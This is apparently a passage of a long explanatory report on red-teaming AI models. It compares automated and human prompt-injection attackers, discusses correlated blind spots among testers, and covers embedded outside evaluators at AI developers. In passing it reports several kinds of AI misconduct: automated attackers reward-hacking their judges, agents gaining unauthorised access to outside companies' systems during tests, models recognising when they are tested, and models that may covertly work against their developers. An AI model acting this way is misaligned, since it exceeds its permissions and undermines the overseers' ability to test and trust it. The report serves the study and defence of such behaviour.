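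Individuals did less well. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

The 2025 and 2026 results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search, which used a general-purpose model with no special training. The two studies also scored human attackers differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a success if anyone broke the scenario. Wallace and colleagues used an average, which Nasr and colleagues warn can be misleadingly low because open contests attract beginners. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, so the two papers don't come from rival groups.

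A fair repeat of the comparison would give experts and GPT-Red the same scenarios, the same access to the target and the same scoring rule. For a developer, though, which one scores higher matters less than whether each finds flaws that the other misses.

### Pooling the attacks

In *Render Before Reading* (September 2026), Zhang, Baroian and colleagues used both human and automated attackers to test a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before a model reads it. The defence is used because models are less likely to obey instructions in images. The researchers paid about 20,000 dollars for seven experts to spend 144 hours attacking four models that handled simulated banking tasks. Of the two automated attackers, one learned to write short additions to a fixed attack, and the other rewrote whole attacks based on feedback.

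The researchers then tested every model, with and without the defence, against every attack anyone had found. Each case paired one user task with one attacker's goal, and they counted it as broken if any attack worked. The table shows how many of 42 cases the attackers broke.

| Model | Experts only, no defence | All attacks, no defence | Experts only, with defence | All attacks, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
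| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues published percentages, which convert to these counts. They write that the pooled results cover 45 cases, but the percentages for these four models convert to whole numbers only if the total is 42 cases.

The result for GPT-5.4 mini is the best argument for pooling human and automated attacks. Seven experienced people missed 15 cases where the automated attacks succeeded. The experts' results alone would have put the success rate at 48 percent instead of 83. Attackers can use whichever method works, so the pooled figure is closer to what a developer needs to know.

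The automated attacks added nothing for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But Zhang and colleagues only replayed attacks developed against weaker models and never ran the automated attackers against these two, so the result doesn't show that automation is useless against stronger models. The experts attacked both models directly and found flaws that a standard list of attacks would probably have missed. In a broader set of tasks, seven fixed attacks had broken none of 130 cases on Opus 4.7.

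Replaying attacks in new settings also helps. When the second automated attacker worked directly against the defended GPT-5.4 mini, its best attack succeeded in 4.0 percent of cases. An attack it had developed against the undefended version succeeded in 21.3 percent when replayed against the defended one. A team that had developed attacks only against the defended version would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of about five.

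### Strategies and goals still come from people

Some automated red teams choose from strategies that people have already described. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft to test AI agents that use tools. People supply broad categories of risk, such as leaks of private information, and a model turns them into specific test cases. A second model then picks strategies from a library compiled from earlier research and revises each attack that fails.

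This helps with both skill and coverage. The generated cases covered about two and a half times as many specific risks as those from simpler methods. After training, a small attacking model succeeded twice as often as before and outperformed one roughly 80 times its size, so an effective attacker need not be expensive. But neither improvement adds categories that people left out or strategies missing from the library.

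GPT-Red can invent strategies, but it too works on goals and tasks that people set. OpenAI made most of GPT-Red's practice tasks by converting ones it already used to train its models. GPT-Red therefore practices on a wide range of realistic tasks, and its coverage can grow as OpenAI adds new ones. But a use that nobody thought to train the models for will probably be missing from GPT-Red's practice too.

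The toolkit from Dheekonda and colleagues automates much of the remaining work. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them, and sorts the results by severity. In the company's own demonstration, about 85 percent of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded, and no one had to write code. The user still has to say what to look for. If the retailer asked the agent to look for address leaks and refund fraud, the retailer wouldn't learn that its assistant misinforms honest customers about the returns policy.

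### Errors of the judge

A human tester will usually notice when a strange reply isn't a real success. An automated attacker learns from whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes, so training tends to lead it to any blind spot the judge has. This is called *reward hacking*, and it means that a judge's error rate may be much higher on replies to a trained attacker than on ordinary replies.

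One of the attackers used by Nasr and colleagues earned a high score by exploiting a known habit of language models, which showed nothing about the defence. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand, and they advise others to watch what the attacker is doing instead of relying on one automatic score. Wallace and colleagues also describe attackers that exploited ambiguous rules, so that the checking program recorded a violation even though the target had behaved reasonably.

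Even without reward hacking, a small error rate produces many false reports when the number of conversations is large. Suppose the retailer runs 100,000 automated conversations, of which 100 leak an address. Its judge catches 90 percent of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless conversations. It will report 90 real leaks and about 500 false ones. A person who spent five minutes on each report would need about 49 hours to check them all.

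The burden of judging results depends on what counts as a failure. A program can check whether a refund went out or an order disappeared. Such checks rarely require judgment, though the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran still needed human judges to rule on some appeals. Automation is therefore likely to work best for prompt injection that leads to a visible action, and less well for harmful answers, which need a judge with subject knowledge.

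### More successful attacks, weaker defence

Developers often train a model on the attacks that broke it, so an automated red team that finds more of these attacks should produce a safer model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption with two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both attacked two small open-weight models on 560 training cases. The researchers trained each model on each attacker's successful attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of good behaviour. They then tested the retrained models with three other kinds of attack on 40 new cases.

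PISmith was a much better attacker than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75 percent of the training cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent and collected 4,282. The table shows how many of the 40 new cases the most successful of the three other attacks broke after training.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
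|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The attacker with more successes led to the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large. The others amount to one or two cases. The experiment is good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee a stronger defence, but weak evidence that they usually lead to a weaker one.

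He and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of variety. An attacker that gets the same reward for every success gains nothing by looking for a second strategy once it has a good one. It can produce thousands of differently worded attacks that all exploit one weakness, and training on them may fix only that weakness. Both attackers already had some incentive to vary their attacks, but it applied more to wording than to strategy.

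The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that known strategies don't explain. In their tests on three models trained this way, attacks that adapted to the target succeeded 0 to 10 percent of the time. The system depends on language models to identify strategies and decide whether they are new, so its judgments of variety can be wrong in the same ways as any other automated judgment.

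A low attack success rate can also hide damage to the model. With no attack present, Llama-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before training and about 16 percent after imitation training. An assistant that rarely completes tasks is hard to misuse, but it is also of little use to the retailer.

### Where the limits move

Automation reduces the need for attack craft more than for any other skill. For the kinds of attack it has practised, at least, GPT-Red can supply the persistence and technical inventiveness that the retailer hired an outside specialist for. Subject knowledge is still necessary, but at different stages. The former fraud investigator would spend less time chatting with the assistant and more time writing goals, defining an improper refund and reading the cases that the judge flagged. A mistake in any of these tasks would affect thousands of conversations rather than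 just one.

Coverage improves most where people can list the possibilities and a program can check the outcome. The retailer could run its 38,400 combinations many times and repeat them after every update. The hard part is then deciding what belongs on the list, which tasks the attacker practises on and which parts of the system it may touch. More computing power doesn't settle these questions. But if a program handles the routine attacks, the retailer's testers will have more time for unplanned testing. If they find a new kind of flaw, the program can look for it in every later version.

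## Why internal teams may miss what developers missed

Suppose the furniture retailer had left all the testing to three of the engineers who built its assistant. One of them designed the order lookup on the assumption that the assistant would open only the logged-in customer's record, and explained it to the others that way. None of the three is likely to ask for a stranger's address, so together they would be hardly more likely to find the leak than one of them alone. *Correlated misses* are flaws that several testers all overlook more often than they would if their misses were independent. When misses are correlated, the size of a team is a poor guide to how much confidence to place in a test that finds nothing.

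### How a team comes to share a blind spot

Kennedy and colleagues repeat three common complaints about in-house red teams. The testers know too much about what the developer expects, they use the developer's categories of harm instead of ones that users might name, and they are too similar to one another. These complaints cover at least five causes, and a developer has to know which one applies before it can fix the problem.

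One cause is that testers and developers share a threat model. If the retailer's threat model leaves out rogue employees, its testers won't look at what a rogue employee could do, however skilled they are. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Its case rests on eight claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". Testers who stay within a threat model can't check whether it is sufficient. A developer could test this by giving the same testers a new threat model, written by someone who hasn't seen the old one. If they then find a flaw they missed before, lack of skill wasn't the reason they missed it.

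Shared information has a similar effect. Design documents describe what a system should do, and a tester who has read that the lookup checks the customer's identity may not try it with a false one. To test for this, the retailer could brief half its testers fully and tell the other half only what a customer would know. Any flaws that only the less informed testers found would suggest that the briefing had steered the others away from them. The fully briefed testers would probably also find some flaws that the others missed, which would show how much the briefing helped.

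Similar backgrounds affect both what testers try and what they recognise as a failure. *Security practices in AI development* cites evidence that the human preferences used to train language models represent only some social groups. Testers from the same groups may see nothing wrong with the replies the model has learned to give. A developer could check for this by asking people with different backgrounds to rate the same conversations and to attack the same system for the same length of time.

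Outside testers may have much the same background as the developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent. Even if METR's judgments are honest, its staff may have learned to worry about the same things as the AI company employees they mix with.

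Sometimes testers suspect a flaw but aren't allowed to look for it. A retailer's product team, for example, might put the order lookup off limits because another department owns it. More imaginative testers wouldn't solve this problem. If the retailer's records showed that many later incidents came from parts of the system that earlier exercises had excluded, that would be evidence of it.

Pressure to release can also affect how testers report a flaw they have found. A team that discovers the address leak two days before launch may describe it vaguely or rate it as minor. To detect this, the retailer could ask people with no stake in the launch to rate the same findings, without telling them who found each one or when. If the team's own severity ratings were lower, and the gap grew as launches approached, pressure would be the likely explanation.

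### Why a second team like the first adds so little

Software engineers have studied correlated misses for decades because of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers first proposed the method in 1978, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. In 1985 the software reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others, and their reasoning also applies to red teams.

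Let *q* be the chance that a team of a certain kind misses a particular flaw. It is low for an obvious flaw and high for an obscure one. Two teams of that kind, working separately, will both miss the flaw with probability *q*². Averaged over all the flaws, this is

E[*q*²] = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*)

Here E means the average, and Var(*q*) is the variance, which measures how much *q* differs between flaws. E[*q*]² is the answer we would get if every flaw were equally hard to find. Since a variance can't be negative, two similar teams never do better than that on average. They do worse whenever some flaws are harder to find than others, even if the teams never speak to each other.

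Imagine a system with 100 flaws. Teams of a certain kind miss 90 of them 10 percent of the time and the other 10 flaws 90 percent of the time. One team misses 18 percent of the flaws on average, so independence predicts that two teams will both miss 0.18², or about 3 flaws in 100. The correct number is

90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 9

The developer has no obvious way to notice the other six. Each team finds 82 flaws on average, and both teams find 73 of the same flaws, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 92. Together the teams have found 91, which suggests that only about one is left.

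More teams of the same kind don't help much:

| Like teams so far | New flaws found by the latest team | Flaws left | Flaws left if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |

The fourth team finds almost no new flaws, so a developer could easily conclude that the system is nearly clean. But the developer would need 22 such teams to bring the expected number of remaining flaws below one. Repairs make the problem harder to see, because they remove the flaws that are easy to find and leave the obscure ones. Retraining a model on successful attacks has the same effect, because a flaw that one kind of tester keeps missing never enters the training data, so it stays in the model and the next team can miss it too.

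Littlewood and Miller extended the mathematics in 1989 to teams of different kinds. If team A misses a flaw with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> and team B with probability *q*<sub>B</sub>, the average chance that both miss it is

E[*q*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub>] = E[*q*<sub>A</sub>] × E[*q*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the same flaws are hard for both teams and zero if a flaw's difficulty for one team is unrelated to its difficulty for the other. Unlike the variance, it can be negative, which happens when each team tends to find what the other misses.

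Suppose the developer's second team misses 30 percent of flaws, easy and hard alike. It finds 70 flaws, compared with the first team's 82, but together they miss only 5.4, while two teams like the first would miss 9. If the second team is as good as the first but struggles with a different set of 10 flaws, together they miss only 2.6, fewer than they would if their misses were independent.

In the extreme case, teams share a threat model or a restricted scope, and every team that follows it misses the excluded flaws with probability 1. Adding teams doesn't help until the threat model or scope changes. A high *q* can also have a cause other than shared assumptions: some flaws may be hard for everyone to find, in which case outsiders will miss them too. The developer can't tell which cause applies until it tries a different kind of team.

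### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the 1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs. The Airbus A310 used two to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed by too much. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently.

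Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against another version they had good reason to trust.

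Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Bad habits learned from the same teachers don't explain the result, because in a first analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Experience didn't prevent shared errors either. The programmer who had done the most work of this kind, including at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

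About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson offer two explanations relevant to red teaming. Some parts of a problem may mislead most people in the same way, or programmers may make many individual mistakes that ordinary testing catches, leaving the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, a red team that starts after the developer has tested and repaired a system will face mostly the flaws that people like the developer tend to miss.

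The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Writing a program also differs from attacking one, so the tenfold excess doesn't estimate how often red teams miss the same flaws. The experiment does show that having people work separately is not enough to make their errors independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. A developer that multiplies its teams' miss rates together is therefore assuming independence, which it would have to prove.

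### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that people have started experimenting with this again. A developer can just as easily run a dozen automated red teams. Whether this is better than running one depends on how different the models behind them are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared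 with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set of models and 7 in the larger. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the larger set. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. As models improve, a developer may therefore gain less variety by buying its attacker model from a competitor.

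These figures measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They don't measure how often two attackers miss the same flaw, which is what a red team needs to know. But agreement this far above chance suggests that the models share misconceptions, which could easily lead attackers to miss the same flaws.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

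The last figure is more relevant for attackers, because a red team needs only one of the 15 programs to get the assistant to reveal an address. The figure is inflated, though, since one of 15 models answering a multiple-choice question will often be right by luck. When a panel of models instead votes on whether a reply was harmful, those that share a misconception can outvote the one that got it right. A mixture of models should therefore help most where a simple program can confirm each success.

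The risk of shared errors seems greatest when the attacker, target and judge all belong to the same model family, as with GPT-Red and the OpenAI models it attacks. If the attacker and target have learned the same incomplete idea of what a harmful request looks like, the attacker may never try the requests that the target would fail to recognise, and a judge with the same idea may approve the target's reply.

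The evidence is strongest for models used as judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a judge gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company or family. This is a reason to be cautious about the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment in Claude models.

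The evidence that an attacker model shares blind spots with targets from its own family is indirect, and there is a good argument against the idea. A close relative of the target may be better at predicting its habits, and an attacker that learns by trial and error can go beyond the ideas it started with. GPT-Red did much better than people in the same contest scenarios, even though it was attacking a model from its own family. Researchers could test this by giving attackers from several families the same method and number of attempts, then comparing which flaws each one finds. A grid of attackers and targets like the one Panfilov and colleagues built would suit this well.

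### What outsiders have found

In 2025, AISI tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the work revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Both companies also test their own safeguards, so their staff had presumably missed some of these flaws. But Beaumont doesn't report what the internal teams had already found or how long they had spent testing.

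Without those facts, readers can learn little from a list of new finds about whether outsiders see things differently. In the worked case above, a second team identical to the first found nine new flaws just by testing the system again. The weaker but different team would have found 12.6, and only the extra 3.6 would have come from being different. To measure the effect of that difference, a developer would need to compare the outsiders with a second internal team given the same time and access.

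AISI also brought new methods, and its mix of biosecurity experts and attack specialists may have been better suited to the testing than the companies' own teams. A developer could hire such people or learn the methods itself. AISI's findings are good evidence that the companies needed more testing, but not that the testers had to be outsiders.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) provides a more direct example. METR noted low-severity misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment hadn't caught, though extra time could again explain part of the difference.

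More hours of testing can't easily replace lived experience. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, worked with 20 people who had attended universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on graduates of these universities, and employers may rate them below graduates of elite universities even when they perform equally well. Others can easily overlook this prejudice because it looks like a judgment of merit. In a session of 120 to 150 minutes, each participant tried to get language models to express the prejudice and answered psychological questionnaires before and after.

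The participants used their own experience of discrimination to develop strategies for finding bias. The harms of this work included stress and negative thoughts about their group, though many also felt more in control. To limit harm, the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

The study had no comparison team of people from elite universities, so it can't show that the participants found more than such a team would have. The researchers had also selected people who reported painful experiences of the stereotype, and a random group of regional graduates might have done less well. An earlier experiment that they cite comes closer to a fair comparison. In it, people from a stereotyped group rated conversations as more harmful than people from outside the group did. Both groups rated the same conversations, so extra time or a better attack can't explain the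 difference. But the experiment tested only how people judge replies, not how good they are at provoking them.

An outside view can also change how people interpret evidence they already have. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

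This difference matters because limited ability keeps models safe only temporarily. The conclusion for July was the same either way, but if METR is right, the same safeguards could be inadequate for a more capable model.

Extra time or information can't easily explain the disagreement, because METR calls its review "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But the reviewers also had a different job, to look for weaknesses in an argument that Anthropic's staff had written. Other Anthropic employees might have found the same weaknesses if asked. The reviewers weren't fully independent either, since Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

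A better comparison would give insiders and outsiders the same task. Anthropic came close to this with an earlier report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from misalignment was very low but not fully negligible. It published the report with one review from inside the company and another from METR. If more developers published both kinds of review, and recorded each side's hours and access, readers could see which criticisms only the outsiders had made.

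### What insiders can see

Defenders of internal teams can reply that outsiders also have blind spots. An employee knows how the parts of a system fit together, which past repairs were rushed and where the logs are. An outsider who sees only the chat window may spend a week working out something an engineer at the company could have explained quickly.

One of Anthropic's own investigations supports both sides. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems without permission, because an error left the tests connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents.

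The search missed a set of records that also belonged in that group. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of work and found nothing else as serious.

The staff's belief about which tests had internet access had limited the first search. They noticed the gap only when they had to assemble the records for METR, so METR's involvement helped even though it didn't find the incident. But no outsider could have searched those 481 million records without Anthropic's help. An outside organisation had built the tests that contained the original error, so independence from Anthropic didn't prevent that mistake.

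Insiders sometimes catch their own long-standing mistakes too. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs it uses to detect harmful requests. Anthropic was slow to notice the gap but eventually disclosed it. An outsider without access to the company's records might never have learned of it.

Outside reviewers can still disagree with a developer after getting better access to its evidence. In May 2026, after seeing some non-public material, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. METR had much fuller access to the evidence for the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe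 had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A lack of information therefore probably doesn't fully explain METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

An organisation can also try to create an outside view among its own staff. Majumdar and colleagues describe a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War, because before the war analysts had reportedly all agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. The unit, called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), had the job of challenging prevailing assumptions. A developer could give a few employees the same job and keep them away from the product team's briefings. This might prevent them from adopting the team's threat model, but they would still have similar backgrounds and the same employer.

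The worked case gives a rough idea of how much access matters. Each internal team misses 18 percent of flaws. An outside team that misses half of the easy flaws and half of the hard ones is as useful as a second internal team, because either one, paired with the first internal team, leaves nine flaws unfound. If a lack of access makes the outside team miss more than half, the developer would do better to run another internal exercise or give the outside team more access.

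## Whether outside evaluators working inside a developer would help

The furniture retailer could give its outside specialist a desk beside the engineers, a company laptop and permission to read the code. The specialist would probably see within a day that the order lookup gave access to every customer's record, and could report it without embarrassing a colleague.

An *embedded assessment* is a similar arrangement at an AI developer, in which independent evaluators conduct a review with employee-like access inside the company. Without one, the developer has to rely on independent outsiders who see little or on employees who depend on the company for their pay.

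Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model through an external connection shortly before its release, and some had less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at this stage is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal testing. Apollo thinks tests of the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a developer's procedures as on the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, but this matters less if evaluators can read records of their ordinary work.

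### The GovAI proposal

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the research organisation GovAI, argues in detail for placing outside evaluators inside developers. It concentrates on the risks from a developer's own use of AI to write code, run experiments and train other models. These risks depend on what tasks and permissions the models have and who checks their work. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time.

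The paper also argues that having evaluators work on site can be safer than giving them remote access. Remote access exposes passwords and keys to theft, and a thief might use them to steal the model. On site, the developer can supply the laptops, log what evaluators do and check what they take away.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle:

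| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of the developer's own AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether its models are aligned |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Continuously, or for as long as each review needs if a permanent presence isn't yet feasible |
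| When should they investigate? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | An advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What should they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, from which the developer may remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings |
| Who should hear about serious problems? | A named senior employee, and then the board or another oversight body |

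The recommendation to stay continuously is the most demanding. A developer may change its models, tools and monitoring soon after a visit ends, and evaluators who have left can't check whether its repairs work. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may also choose times when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, which food and drug inspectors use, would make that harder, but a developer may need notice to vet visitors and arrange secure access.

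Charnock and colleagues would eventually like evaluators to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. They expect this to be difficult while developers take part voluntarily. Their recommendations draw on two short pilots and practice in other industries, so the design they propose is plausible but untested.

### Two short pilots

METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The exercise uncovered several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

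This is good evidence that access matters, since an outside tester would have had little chance of finding that weakness. But an internal team with the same task and the same three weeks might have found it too, so it is weaker evidence that independence matters.

The second pilot took place at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team consisted of two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions raised by earlier drafts.

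The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment for the work. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR's report can help readers understand what the agents in the incident did that week, but not whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

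### From pledges to agreements

The chief executives of both companies have since promised evaluators more access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. His plan gives an outside team ongoing access, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

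METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was more limited than what Amodei described, because METR worked from the report alone. An embedded team could check the report against the systems it describes.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table combines the plan with what the evaluators announced.

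| Evaluator | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a preliminary agreement covers a later test of monitoring |
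| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. That would be enough time to repeat experiments and follow up on surprises.

The non-profit research lab Transluce describes the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will be able to read the models' raw reasoning. They will also get selected tests and many transcripts. They can request more, and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee,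 an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### When access is narrower than promised

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also presents its project as a step towards the full arrangement.

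By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about whether Apollo would get even the access in its agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also reports that Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, judged in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's plan.

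The two accounts may be partly compatible, because Apollo's assessment has two stages and Chen was talking about initial access. But if Meinke's description applies to the whole pilot, Apollo can't do the assessment OpenAI announced, which was to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Records from one part of one model's training can't show what models did during months of internal use.

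The worked case from the previous section gives an idea of how much scope matters. There, one internal team left 18 of 100 flaws unfound, and an outside team that missed half of everything cut this to 9. Suppose an embedded team instead misses 30 percent of the flaws in the parts of the system it may examine, and all of the flaws elsewhere. If it may examine a share *s* of the system, and the flaws are spread evenly, the number left is

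18 × (1 − 0.7*s*)

If the embedded team has full access, 5.4 flaws remain. With access to a quarter of the system, about 15 remain, so the team does much worse than the outsiders. It does better than them only if it is allowed to examine more than about 71 percent of the system. A narrow embedded assessment can still be worthwhile, because outsiders can't see some flaws, such as a gap in who reviews an alarm. But if the embedded evaluators find nothing wrong, readers learn little about the parts the evaluators couldn't examine.

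### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before they published anything, and the company treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

The Hugging Face investigators had somewhat more freedom. METR (2026) explains that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They also changed the emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than not knowing whether anything important is missing.

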